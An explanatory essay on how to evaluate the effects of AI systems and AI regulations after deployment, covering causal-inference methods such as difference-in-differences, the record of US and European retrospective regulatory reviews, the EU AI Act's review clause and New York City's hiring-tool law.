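# How to evaluate the consequences of AI systems after they have been deployed

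## What it means to evaluate an AI system after release

An ex post evaluation is a study of what a system or rule has changed since it took effect. The system might be a chatbot, a program that ranks patients for treatment, or a model that drafts decisions on benefit claims. The rule might be a law on how organisations may use such systems. Evaluators compare what happened with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the system or rule. Most of the difficulty arises because nobody can observe the counterfactual. Researchers in medicine and economics have worked around this problem for much longer than those studying AI. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) notes that few such studies exist for AI in public services.

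The word "evaluation" can be confusing because AI researchers mostly use it for tests of a model. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), which drew on interviews with 16 experts, found no agreed meaning. Some people use the word only for tests of the model and its outputs, while others also use it for studies of the effects on users and society. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between first-order effects, such as whether an output is accurate or toxic, and second-order effects, which are the longer-term results of people using the system. Benchmarks, which score a model on a fixed set of test tasks, measure first-order effects, so they cannot establish whether AI assistants improve the quality of people's work, which is a second-order effect.

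### Forecasts, monitoring, audits and investigations

Suppose a benefits agency buys an AI tool that reads applications and drafts decisions for caseworkers to sign. The company that built the model is the developer, and the agency that uses it is the deployer. Before the purchase, someone will probably have written an ex ante assessment, which forecasts the tool's effects, such as how many days it will cut from the average wait and how many staff hours it will save. Once the tool is running, the agency's monitoring will track its error rate and downtime each week. In a compliance audit, an auditor may check whether caseworkers read the drafts before signing them, as the agency's procedures require. If the tool wrongly stops four hundred families' payments, an incident investigation will reconstruct how it happened.

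All of this can supply material for an ex post evaluation, but it is not itself an evaluation. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the British government's central guidance on evaluation, treats monitoring as a way to check whether an organisation did what it said it would do and to track its measures of success. Under the same guidance, impact evaluation must establish what changed, by how much, and how far the intervention was responsible. The last step is called attribution, which means deciding how much of an outcome, or which individual cases of it, a system caused.

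People often confuse three questions about the benefits tool: whether it performed as specified, whether the agency followed the rules, and what it changed in the world. The answer to one does not determine the answers to the others. The tool may read every payslip correctly, and every caseworker may follow procedure, while claimants wait as long as before because the delay comes from employers who are slow to confirm wages. A tool that misses its accuracy target may still shorten the wait, but it may also increase the number of appeals. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) warns that AI can merely shift burdens to another part of the workflow.

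Official usage does not always separate these questions. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report by Rao, Keller and colleagues for the US standards agency NIST, divides monitoring into six categories. RadarFirst's *Why AI Incident Management Must Evolve* lists them as functionality, operational, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Functionality corresponds roughly to performance against specification, and compliance to rule-following. Large-scale impacts are different because measuring them requires some estimate of what would have happened without the system.

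Interpreting an error count requires knowing the exposure, or how much the system was used. Forty wrongful refusals are an error rate of 2% if the tool made 2,000 decisions, but 0.02% if it made 200,000. Measuring the tool's effect also requires comparing that rate with what would have happened without it. If caseworkers without the tool would wrongly refuse 3% of the same claims, a tool with a 2% error rate has reduced harm.

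### Potential outcomes and comparison groups

Statisticians write the problem down in a notation that goes back to Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and that Donald Rubin took up in the 1970s. Each claimant has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the number of days she waits for a decision if her office uses the tool, and Y(0) the number of days she waits if it does not. The effect of the tool on her is

Y(1) − Y(0).

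If she would wait 12 days with the tool and 19 without it, the effect is −7 days. But her claim goes through one office, once, so only one of the two waits happens. *From controlled to undisciplined data* (2020) credits Paul Holland with naming this "the fundamental problem of causal inference" and points out that more data does not remove it. Evaluators still see only one of the two outcomes for each additional claimant.

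Observing the same person twice does not reveal both potential outcomes either. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the example of someone whose headache persists without aspirin and later goes away after a tablet. The headache might have gone away by then even without the tablet.

Evaluators therefore estimate the average effect, the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over many people, instead of the effect on each individual. For this they need a comparison group of people, firms or places not exposed to the system, whose outcomes substitute for the missing Y(0).

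Comparing users with non-users can mislead when there is a confounder, something that affects both who uses the system and the outcome. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, give the example of a doctor who prefers one of two treatments for sicker patients, so that the treatments appear to differ even if they work equally well. The distortion can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. *A First Course in Causal Inference* simulates 500 patients for whom a treatment is slightly harmful on average, with an effect of about −0.5 on the outcome scale. When a doctor who knows how each patient would respond treats only those the treatment won't harm, the treated patients score 2.17 points higher than the untreated. When the doctor assigns treatment by coin toss, the difference is −0.55, close to the true average effect.

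When treatment is assigned at random, it doesn't depend on the patient's condition, and software makes random assignment easy. A deployer can keep a holdout, a randomly chosen group that receives a new system later than others or not at all. The UK government guidance recommends that evaluators consider randomised designs first, because a department can usually control who gets access to a digital tool and when.

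Randomisation alone does not prevent interference, which occurs when the system affects people in the comparison group. *Causal Inference* (2025) uses the standard example of vaccines, where a person's chance of infection depends partly on whether their neighbours are vaccinated. In the benefits agency, interference would occur if offices with the tool passed their difficult claims to offices without it. Waits would then rise in the comparison group, making the tool look better than it is.

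### The benefit offices: six days or three

Now some (invented) numbers. Some of the agency's offices adopt the tool and others carry on as before.

| Average days to a decision | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices that adopted the tool | 20 | 14 | −6 |
| Offices without the tool | 20 | 17 | −3 |

A press release would say that AI cut waiting times by six days. That is the before-and-after figure, and it is correct only if waits would otherwise have stayed at 20. They fell by three days in offices that had no tool, perhaps because fewer people applied that year or because the agency shortened the form. Subtracting the change in the comparison group from the change in the adopting group gives the difference-in-differences estimate:

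(14 − 20) − (17 − 20) = −6 + 3 = −3 days.

So the estimated counterfactual for the adopting offices is 17 days, and the tool gets credit for half of the improvement.

Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, trace the method to the 1840s and call it the most common research design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences. It appeals partly because the two groups need not start at the same level. Suppose the adopting offices had started at 24 days and dropped to 18, while the other offices dropped from 20 to 17. Comparing only the "after" figures would make the adopting offices look a day slower, but the difference-in-differences is still a saving of three days.

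What the estimate does need is parallel trends. Without the tool, the average wait in the adopting offices would have changed by the same amount as it did in the other offices. In symbols, with E for an average:

E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before, adopting offices] = E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before, other offices].

The left-hand side includes the wait that adopting offices would have had after the change if they had not adopted the tool. Nobody can observe that wait, so the assumption is untestable, as *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) explains, and the three-day estimate is only as credible as the argument for that assumption. For example, if the adopting offices also hired staff that year and would have reached 15 days without the tool, then the tool saved one day, but if they would have reached 13 days, it added one day to the wait.

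Researchers usually look for support for the assumption by checking whether waits in the two groups moved together in the years before adoption. This is worth doing, but parallel earlier trends are neither necessary nor sufficient for the assumption to hold, according to *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025). For example, waits at two offices can move together for five years, then diverge in the month that one office gets both a new manager and a new tool.

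*What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) stresses that trends that are parallel in days are generally not parallel in percentages. For an office that starts at 20 days, a fall of three days is the same as a fall of 15%, but for the offices that began at 24 days, the two differ. If waits everywhere would have fallen by three days without the tool, the counterfactual for these offices is 21 days and the tool saved three. If waits everywhere would have fallen by 15%, the counterfactual is 20.4 days and the tool saved 2.4. We can't tell from the data which assumption is right. The table above avoids this problem only because both groups happen to start at 20 days.

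Baker and colleagues add a condition they call no anticipation, which means the tool must not affect waits before it arrives. Suppose the adopting offices normally took 18 days, and the "before" figure was 20 only because half the caseworkers were away learning the new software. Then two days of the six-day drop are a return to normal, and the tool saved only one day.

Even a sound estimate of three days saved is an average over the offices that chose to adopt the tool, and it may not apply to those that did not. The average also depends on whether each office or each claimant is given equal weight, and the two results can differ widely. In the health-insurance expansion that Baker and colleagues use as their example, California made up 4.5% of the US states that expanded coverage in 2014 but 27.7% of the adults living in them. An average can also hide the fact that some people were made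 worse off. If the tool speeds up simple claims by eight days and slows down complicated ones by two, and there are equal numbers of each, the average saving is still three days.

### Average effects and individual causes

A claimant who lost her flat after the agency wrongly refused her application wants to know whether the tool caused this. An average effect across claimants does not show what happened in her case. Dawid and Musio distinguish the "effects of causes", which a trial or a difference-in-differences study estimates, from the "causes of effects", which concern an outcome that has already happened to a particular person.

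The main example is a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show general causation, that the drug can cause diabetes, and then specific causation, that it had done so in their own cases. The court held that they had not established general causation for doses of 10, 20 and 40 milligrams, though it could be considered for 80. It also found that specific causation could not be established in the two test cases, and Pfizer won.

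John Stuart Mill had noticed by 1843 that the effects of causes are much easier to study than the causes of effects. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) quotes his remark and says that statisticians have mostly ignored the warning. Suppose, for example, a good evaluation shows that the tool in the benefit offices raised wrongful refusals from two in a hundred claims to three. That is solid evidence of harm and a sufficient reason to fix the tool or withdraw it, but it does not show which of the three refused claimants would have been paid without the tool. Estimating the probability for any one of them takes further assumptions.

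### A system and a rule about it

HM Treasury defines an "intervention" as anything intended to bring about change, including a regulation or a change in how an organisation delivers a service. Evaluators use the same methods for both, but the counterfactuals differ.

Suppose a regulation requires a caseworker to review every refusal the tool drafts. An evaluation of the tool compares offices that have it with offices that don't. An evaluation of the regulation, called a retrospective review when a government evaluates its own rule, compares what happened under the review requirement with what would have happened if the tools existed without it. The rule may have changed nothing because every office was already reviewing refusals. It may also have deterred some offices from buying the tool. Those offices are a reasonable comparison group for evaluating the tool but a bad one for evaluating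 the rule, because the rule is why they don't have the tool.

### Why general-purpose models are harder

The benefits tool is easy to evaluate, and a drug is comparatively easy. According to the UK government guidance, a randomised evaluation is feasible when the population and outcomes are well defined, the intervention stays stable, and the sample is large enough. The first three conditions are all hard to meet for a frontier model, which is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time.

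An AI model that can be used for many tasks has no single outcome Y to measure. The same model may draft a landlord's letters and answer a question about chest pain. Lipitor has a purpose, a dose and a known list of suspected side effects, and even then the court needed different answers for different doses. The Ada Lovelace Institute observes that it is harder to predict how such models will be used and whom they will affect. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that what a frontier system can do depends on its context, how people prompt it and the other software it connects to. An evaluator can study one use properly, but the result then describes only that use.

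The potential outcome Y(1) makes sense only if the treatment has a single version, which *A First Course in Causal Inference* states as an assumption. This is doubtful even for smoking, since the type of cigarette may matter, and more doubtful for AI, because developers replace models and deployers rewrite the instructions that govern them. Even small changes can alter behaviour unpredictably, as the Ada Lovelace Institute found. A year-long evaluation may therefore average over several different systems without anyone having recorded when each was in use. Under the UK government guidance, evaluators should specify which model an intervention used and how. A stronger remedy is a model snapshot, a preserved copy of the exact version in use at a given time, with its settings and instructions.

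Good evidence about an old version of an AI system only partly applies to a new one. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) considers a newly trained model that predicts better than the models tested in an earlier randomised trial. Outcome data are scarce for cases where the new model is right and the old ones were wrong, because nobody in the trial acted on the right answer. The paper proposes checking the new model's predictions against the correct answers recorded in the trial, and treating correctness as a sign of whether outcomes would have improved or worsened. This gives a range for the effect rather than a single figure. The method also assumes that better predictions lead to better results, and the paper leaves to future work cases where the same prediction from a better model leads to a worse outcome.

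Last, there may be few people without AI left to compare with. The benefits agency can keep its own tool out of some offices, but it doesn't control who has a chatbot on their phone. If caseworkers in the comparison offices use a public model to summarise files, the study measures the difference between more AI and less. If the true saving is four days and half of the comparison caseworkers already get it, the study will estimate a saving of about two days. People who never use the model are also an imperfect comparison, because they compete for jobs with people who do, and such effects can spread through a whole economy.

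## How governments have reviewed their own rules

Governments put far more work into forecasting the effects of their regulations than into checking them afterwards. Every US president since the 1970s has required agencies to assess new rules before issuing them. Presidents have also repeatedly asked for retrospective reviews of existing rules, with much less success. Wiener and Bennear (2019), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, call this a puzzle, because both political parties have wanted such reviews for decades and Europe shows the same imbalance. The reasons for the imbalance also matter for AI laws, because legislators are now writing review clauses into them.

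### The ten-year reviews

Section 610 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 requires US federal agencies to review any rule that has a "significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities", meaning small businesses, small local governments and other small organisations. Each agency had to publish a plan and review its existing rules within ten years, and it must review each new rule within ten years of issuing it. It must also announce each year which rules it will review in the next twelve months, so that the public can comment.

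The law gives reviewers five things to consider: whether the rule is still needed, what complaints people have made, how complex the rule is, whether it overlaps with other rules, and how long ago the agency last evaluated it or how much conditions have changed. None of these requires the agency to estimate what would have happened without the rule, so an agency could comply fully and still not know what its rule had changed.

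Many agencies did not get that far. In 1992 the Chief Counsel for Advocacy at the Small Business Administration (SBA), who monitors compliance with the act, asked at least 83 departments and agencies what they had done. Only 55 replied, and just 13 of those had published a plan, according to *Reexamining Rules*, a 2008 report by the Congressional Research Service. Most of the other 42 answered that none of their rules had a significant impact on small entities.

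The act doesn't define "significant" or "substantial", so each agency can decide whether the law applies to it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once decided that a rule fell below the threshold even though more than 5,000 small firms would each have to pay more than $5,000. Other agencies argued that the underlying statute, not their rule, created the burden, or that the states would impose the costs. Some asked whether amending a rule restarts the ten-year review period. If it does, an agency can avoid review indefinitely by amending the rule once a decade.

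Even the SBA had done no section 610 reviews by the late 1990s. It said it had already reviewed all its rules during the Clinton administration's reform drive. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, read the announcements of those reviews and concluded that they did not meet the act's requirements.

GAO also counted the public notices of reviews in the Unified Agenda, a twice-yearly catalogue of federal agencies' forthcoming regulatory work. In 1998, each edition had about 4,500 entries from 61 bodies. *Regulatory Flexibility Act* (GAO, 1999) found 22 entries labelled as section 610 reviews in the April edition, of which two appeared to meet the law's notice requirements. In the November edition, one of 31 did. Many of the entries announced the results of completed reviews, too late for anyone to comment. GAO could not determine how many reviews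 were missing because nobody kept a list of which rules qualified.

The Department of Transportation took a stricter view of its duties. It reasoned that a rule's impact can change a lot in ten years, so an agency cannot rely on what it predicted when it issued the rule. It therefore committed to reviewing all its rules between 1998 and 2008.

### Reviews that agencies chose for themselves

Presidents have pushed for reviews through executive orders, which bind agencies without a vote in Congress, and through less formal requests. Carter ordered periodic reviews. Reagan had a task force recommend changes to existing rules, and George H. W. Bush told agencies to look for unnecessary burdens. Clinton required each agency to set up a review programme, and George W. Bush asked the public three times to suggest rules to reform. Obama told agencies to modify, streamline, expand or repeal rules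 based on what they learned.

GAO's *Reexamining Regulations* (2007) covered nine agencies that had issued almost 60% of all final federal rules between 2001 and 2006. The agencies reported more than 1,300 reviews over those six years. GAO defined a review broadly, as any assessment made mainly to decide whether a rule had worked, whether to keep it, or whether its costs and benefits matched the forecast. Some of these reviews involved very little analysis. SBA officials said they did no analysis of their own in a section 610 review if the public sent no comments. In one review that GAO examined, the agency concluded that its rule needed no changes because nobody had commented.

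In its 2007 report, GAO found that reviews required by law or by the president most often ended with no change to the rule. Officials at most of the agencies said that reviews they began on their own initiative led to changes more often. GAO could not measure this directly because agencies had not documented many of their voluntary reviews. But when it looked at the reasons agencies gave for the rule changes they listed in December 2006, it found that EPA had attributed 63 of its 64 changes to its own discretion.

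Voluntary and scheduled reviews select rules differently, so the comparison doesn't show that agencies should be left to choose which rules to review. An agency starts a voluntary review when a company petitions, a technology changes or its own staff spot a problem, so it already has reason to think the rule needs changing. A scheduled review takes whichever rule comes due. The Agricultural Marketing Service, for example, completed 11 section 610 reviews that led to no changes, but in nine of those cases it had already modified the rules repeatedly in the preceding decade. The figures also give no information about rules that work badly without anybody complaining.

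In 2014, GAO reported that almost all the reviews agencies had completed under Obama's orders had led to changes in rules or to other action. Agencies may have become good at reviewing, or they may have picked rules they already intended to change.

Reviews required by law can also lead to changes. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, carried out many of its reviews under a law meant to reduce the burden on banks. According to GAO, these reviews led to at least four changes to its rules and, together with the work of other banking regulators, to more than 180 proposals for legislation. Congress then passed an act that eased burdens in nine areas.

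Reviews sometimes reveal problems that no forecast would have included. In 1988 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued a standard for industrial presses that start automatically once a sensor detects that the danger zone is clear. The standard required an approved third party to validate each system. Nobody ever applied for approval to become a validator, so no company could use the systems, and the standard was still unused when the agency reviewed it.

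An agency that wants to know later what a rule achieved has to plan for that when it writes the rule. In *Evaluating Retrospective Review of Regulations in 2014* (2015), the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center examined 22 high-priority rules that agencies proposed in 2014, three years after President Obama's first order on retrospective review. None included a plan for review, and only 36% included quantitative measures of success. Agencies did best at describing the problem they wanted to solve, and worst at setting a date to check the results and explaining how the rule would produce them. The sample is small and covers only one year, but finding no review plans in 22 rules suggests that such plans were rare.

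In *Periodic Retrospective Review* (2021), the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommends that agencies identify the rules that the law requires them to review on a schedule, and consider setting a review schedule for the others.

### Outside the United States

The record elsewhere is no better on average. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, scores its members from 0 to 4 on how they evaluate laws after adoption. The average score for primary laws (those that parliaments pass) rose from 0.89 in 2014 to 1.34 in 2024. Only 9 of the 38 countries, along with the EU, scored 2 or more.

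| Requirement to evaluate primary laws periodically, 2024 | Countries |
|---|---|
| All primary laws | 7 |
| All major primary laws | 4 |
| Some primary laws | 13 |
| None | 14 |

Over the decade, the number of countries that give officials guidance on how to evaluate rules rose from 10 to 26. Many of these countries still did not require evaluation. The part of the score that reflects how systematically countries evaluate rose by only 0.06 points, because governments did not extend their formal requirements. The weakest part of the average score was oversight and quality control, at 0.25 out of 1. The OECD warns that without a systematic approach, governments may choose what to evaluate for political reasons or only after a rule has visibly failed.

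Under the EU's "evaluate first" principle, the European Commission should evaluate an existing law before proposing to change it. The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending and management, judged in 2018 that the Commission's system for reviewing laws was well established but incomplete. Among other weaknesses, it found that review clauses in EU laws often left unclear what kind of review they called for.

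Britain has gone further than section 610 in one respect. Since 2015, ministers who make regulations affecting business have had to either include a clause requiring a post-implementation review within five years or publish their reasons for leaving it out. The department that wrote the rule still decides whether to require a review, but it has to put that decision on record at the start, whereas a US agency can decide years later that its rule never qualified.

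### Why agencies are reluctant

All nine agencies in the 2007 study told GAO that a lack of time and staff was the most critical barrier to reviewing their rules. For example, after a series of mining accidents in 2006, Congress passed a new mine safety law, and the Mine Safety and Health Administration dropped its search for a contractor to help it prioritise reviews. The Federal Aviation Administration also put off its planned reviews for an extended period. Officials at various agencies said that reviews are the first thing cut when money is short.

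The staff shortage is no doubt real, although few of the agencies tracked what their reviews cost, so nobody could say how much staff time the reviews took. Forecasts also take staff time, but agencies produce them because they need a forecast to issue a rule they want. They have no similar need for a review. A staff shortage therefore explains why agencies drop some work, but not why they so often drop the reviews.

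This suggests that the lack of any penalty matters more than the lack of time. When the Chief Counsel for Advocacy got those 42 unhelpful replies in 1992, the SBA did not follow up because it had no authority to compel agencies to plan or conduct reviews. Small businesses can sue over section 610, but a firm that wins gets only a review, which will probably end with no change.

Enforcement can also backfire when agencies decide for themselves whether a law applies. Congress strengthened the Regulatory Flexibility Act in 1996. The Congressional Research Service reports that over the next two and a half years, EPA certified that 96% of its proposed rules would have no significant impact on small entities, up nearly 20 percentage points from the two and a half years before. There is no comparison group, and EPA may simply have proposed milder rules, but the increase is what one would expect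 if tougher obligations gave agencies more reason to certify their rules as exempt.

Another reason, according to Wiener and Bennear, is that agencies find it awkward to criticise their own past policies and analyses. Forecasts of a rule's costs and benefits tend to be only roughly accurate, so an honest review will often find embarrassing errors. This explanation is plausible but hard to test. Awkwardness is not among the main barriers that officials described to GAO, but officials would be unlikely to volunteer it.

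The same authors argue that governments have asked for the wrong kind of review. Governments usually ask an agency whether one of its own rules is obsolete and how to make it cheaper. Such a review can reduce a rule's costs, but it can't show how several rules together affect an industry, whether the expected benefits occurred, or how to improve future forecasts. This argument explains what reviews leave out better than it explains why there are so few. The banking reviews had a narrow mandate to cut burdens, and they were among the most productive that GAO found, measured by the number of burdens cut.

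### Road safety and the environment

Comparing two agencies helps with the remaining issue, which is missing data. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle safety standards, regularly reviews the effects of its rules, while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely does. Lutter (2013), in *Regulatory policy*, surveyed the retrospective studies of federal rules and found only five rules for which anyone had estimated both the costs and a reasonably good measure of the benefits, such as illness or injury avoided. NHTSA had issued all five. EPA presented ordinary rulemaking as though it had come from a retrospective review.

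Lutter attributes most of the difference to data, and above all to the lack of comparison groups at EPA. When a safety standard applies to cars built after a certain date, older cars without the new equipment stay on the same roads for years, and the accident records cover both. Older cars differ in other ways too, so the comparison needs care. A nationwide limit on a pollutant leaves no group still exposed to the old levels, and the illnesses it prevents may take decades to appear.

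Agency officials gave GAO a similar account. Safety regulators, including NHTSA, said that established sources such as death certificates and hospital databases made their reviews much easier. Officials at other agencies complained that they had no baseline, or record of conditions before the rule. Collecting new data was also slow. EPA's water office said that its annual review schedule did not allow enough time to get the approval the Paperwork Reduction Act requires for requesting information from companies.

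The law also treats the two agencies differently. Lutter says the other big hindrance is that EPA is restricted in considering net benefits or cost-effectiveness when it makes rules. An agency has little reason to check whether a rule's costs exceed its benefits if it may not act on the finding.

The contrast also helps test whether embarrassment or competing work explains the lack of reviews. NHTSA has other work to do too, and it would be just as awkward for it to report that one of its safety standards had saved nobody, yet it still reviews its rules. So embarrassment and competing work cannot be enough on their own to stop an agency, at least when the data are good. However, this comparison covers only two agencies, and they differ in too many ways to separate the effects. NHTSA's example also doesn't show that the problem is easy to solve, since five rules with full estimates is a small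 total for a whole federal government.

Agencies are also partly responsible for missing data. Officials who say in 2024 that they have no data on a rule from 2014 may be right, but their predecessors could have collected it. Agencies must record a baseline before a rule takes effect, and most of the rules in the George Washington University study lacked even a quantitative measure of success.

Despite these problems, governments still ask agencies to review their own rules, and Wiener and Bennear themselves give good reasons for doing so. The agency that issued a rule probably has the most data and expertise on it, and it has the legal power to revise the rule, so a finding can lead directly to a change. An outside reviewer might write a more candid report that nobody acts on. Agencies' legal power is limited, however, and officials told GAO that they could not change some rules without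 new legislation. The argument about expertise is stronger, and anyone who proposes outside reviewers has to explain how they would get the agency's data.

### Deregulation in 2025 and 2026

Recent deregulation drives have used the language of review but mostly skipped the evaluation. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to identify at least ten existing rules for repeal for every new one they proposed. In a February order he gave them 60 days to list rules that were unlawful or whose costs outweighed their public benefits. In an April memorandum he told them to repeal unlawful rules without first inviting public comment, wherever an exception in the law allowed it.

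The review needs ex post evaluation to determine whether a rule's costs outweigh its benefits, but not whether the rule is lawful, because lawfulness doesn't depend on what the rule has changed. Sixty days is enough time to reread the original forecast or find an existing study, but not to carry out a new one. Setting a target of ten repeals for each new rule also means deciding how many rules should go without first looking at how they performed.

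The EU's version is milder. In 2026 it amended the AI Act, its risk-based law on AI systems, as part of a wider package to simplify its digital laws. A briefing by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the package as a first step. The second is a "fitness check" of how the EU's digital laws work together, on which the Commission took comments until 11 March 2026. Amending the laws before checking their combined effect is hard to reconcile with "evaluate first".

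The EU could not have evaluated the AI Act's rules on high-risk AI systems before amending the act to postpone them, because the rules had not yet applied to anyone. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which reproduces the official reasons for the amendments, shows that legislators did cite experience from implementing other parts of the act. They also had a practical reason for the delay, since the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 only one had appeared. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes were mostly cosmetic and gave the EU more time.

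### The review clause in the EU AI Act

The AI Act has its own review clause, Article 112. The version that the European Commission had online in April 2026, before the amendments, requires the Commission to check every year whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need changing. More substantial reports follow at longer intervals. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that it updated in October 2026, gives the new starting dates for the high-risk rules. Putting the two together gives this schedule:

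| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Rules begin to apply to the listed high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules begin to apply to high-risk AI in products already under EU safety law |
| 2 August 2028 | First reports due on the high-risk list, transparency, supervision and the Commission's AI Office |
| 2 August 2029 | First full evaluation of the act due, then every four years |
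| 2 August 2031 | Assessment of enforcement due |

On these dates, the first reports are due the same day that the last of the high-risk rules take effect. By then, the rules for listed uses will have applied for eight months. Even the full evaluation in 2029 will have only 20 months of experience with those uses to draw on, compared with three years under the original timetable. EPA and the Federal Communications Commission told GAO in 2007 that reviews every year or two came too soon to observe a rule's effects. The European Commission is likely to have the same problem.

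The content of the 2028 reports is a bigger worry than the dates. Article 112 requires the Commission to pay specific attention to the staffing and funding of national authorities, the fines they have imposed, the technical standards adopted, and the number of companies entering the market. These are all worth knowing, and most are easy to count, but they measure whether Europe has put the act into practice rather than whether, for example, hiring and credit systems treat fewer people unfairly than they would have without it. The Commission must consider the effects of AI on health, safety and fundamental rights when it proposes amendments, but Article 112 does not require it to collect a baseline or find a comparison group.

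The postponement gives researchers until December 2027 to record how high-risk systems perform before the rules apply to them. Some of the data will come from companies, which must monitor their high-risk systems once these are in use. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for the companies' monitoring plans. If the template included the same few outcome measures for every company, evaluators in 2029 could compare the results.

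The Commission will also be judging its own work. It proposed the act, and by August 2028 it must evaluate the powers and resources of the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The main risk may be self-interest rather than awkwardness, since the Commission would benefit from finding that the office needs more staff and stronger powers.

### New York's law on hiring tools

In an early review of an AI law, outsiders checked how New York City's Local Law 144 was working. The law, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that screens job applicants or employees seeking promotion. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the first law in the world to require companies to commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, post a summary of the results, and tell candidates that they use it.

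New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of that enforcement up to June 2025. The department had reviewed the bias audits posted by 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

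The department also could not count on the public to find the violations it had missed. It relied on complaints, but when the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

Employers have much the same freedom that federal agencies have under section 610. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own software does. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports that some have decided their tools fall outside the definition. When an employer has posted no audit, outsiders can't tell whether it is breaking the law or has concluded that the law doesn't apply.

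The Comptroller's audit showed that the department was enforcing the law badly. The department's own records listed one violation in two years, and someone relying on them alone might well have concluded that employers were obeying the law. The audit examined compliance, so it did not show whether the law has made hiring any fairer.

The bias audits that employers publish don't resolve that question either. They report impact ratios, which divide the rate at which a tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool passes 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The ratio doesn't show whether the result is better or worse than it would have been if the company's recruiters had worked without the tool, or if the law had not existed.

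In 2026 the New York City Council ordered a study of how algorithmic and automated hiring tools affect employees. The researchers will first have to find out who uses such tools, and the city does not have a firm list even for its own departments. City & State (2026), covering a later state audit, reported that the city relies on its agencies to declare which AI systems they use.

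## What studies of past rules found and how they were done

Agencies seldom check their own forecasts, but outside researchers and government reviewers have checked enough of them to show a weak pattern. US agencies have tended to overestimate both what their rules would cost and what they would achieve. The individual studies are more useful than their combined results, because each needed a method for estimating what would have happened without the rule.

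### Counting the errors

Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, ran nine case studies, mostly of environmental rules. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) summarises the results, comparing forecasts with 34 outcomes of 24 rules. Morgenstern calls a forecast accurate if it was within roughly 25% of what the later study found.

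Two earlier surveys used much the same margin. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) covers 25 rules, mainly on pollution and workplace safety. A journal published a version with 28 rules in 2000. The White House Office of Management and Budget's *2005 Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulations* covers 47 rules from 1975 to 1996.

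| Survey | Forecast of | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues | Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| | Pollution reduction | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| White House | Cost | 16 | 12 | 12 | 7 |
| | Benefit | 19 | 18 | 2 | 8 |
| Morgenstern | Cost | 10 | 0 | 2 | – |
| | Benefit | 10 | 6 | 6 | – |

All three studies found more overestimates than underestimates of both costs and benefits. They are not independent, because the 2005 review shares 15 rules with the 2000 version of the earlier survey, and Morgenstern worked on two of the three.

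The result for costs also depends heavily on a few studies. The budget office notes that the slight tilt towards overestimated costs in its findings came entirely from one study of energy-efficiency standards for appliances. In Morgenstern's summary, five of the ten cost overestimates appear to come from a newer study of appliance standards, and another four come from a single loan programme in four states. Without those two sources, one overestimate and two underestimates would remain.

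The surveys disagree about whether agencies tend to overestimate the ratio of benefits to costs. The budget office found that agencies had overestimated it for 22 rules and underestimated it for 14. In an earlier survey, Harrington and colleagues found errors in both directions about equally often. The budget office attributes the difference to nine rules in that survey whose forecasts did not come from US federal agencies. Seven of the nine had a higher ratio than forecast.

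Costs and benefits often both fall short of forecasts because the rule did less than expected. Harrington and colleagues cite a 1976 standard for coke ovens, on which industry spent far less than forecast, mainly because many firms did not fully comply.

They also show that a forecast of total cost can be accurate even when the cost per unit of pollution removed is much higher than expected. Suppose regulators estimate that 100 plants each emit 100 units of pollution a day, and a rule makes each plant cut this to 25 at a cost of $200,000. The expected total is $20 million for a reduction of 7,500 units, or about $2,700 per unit. If the plants were actually emitting only 50 units each, the total is still $20 million, but the reduction is only 2,500 units, at $8,000 per unit.

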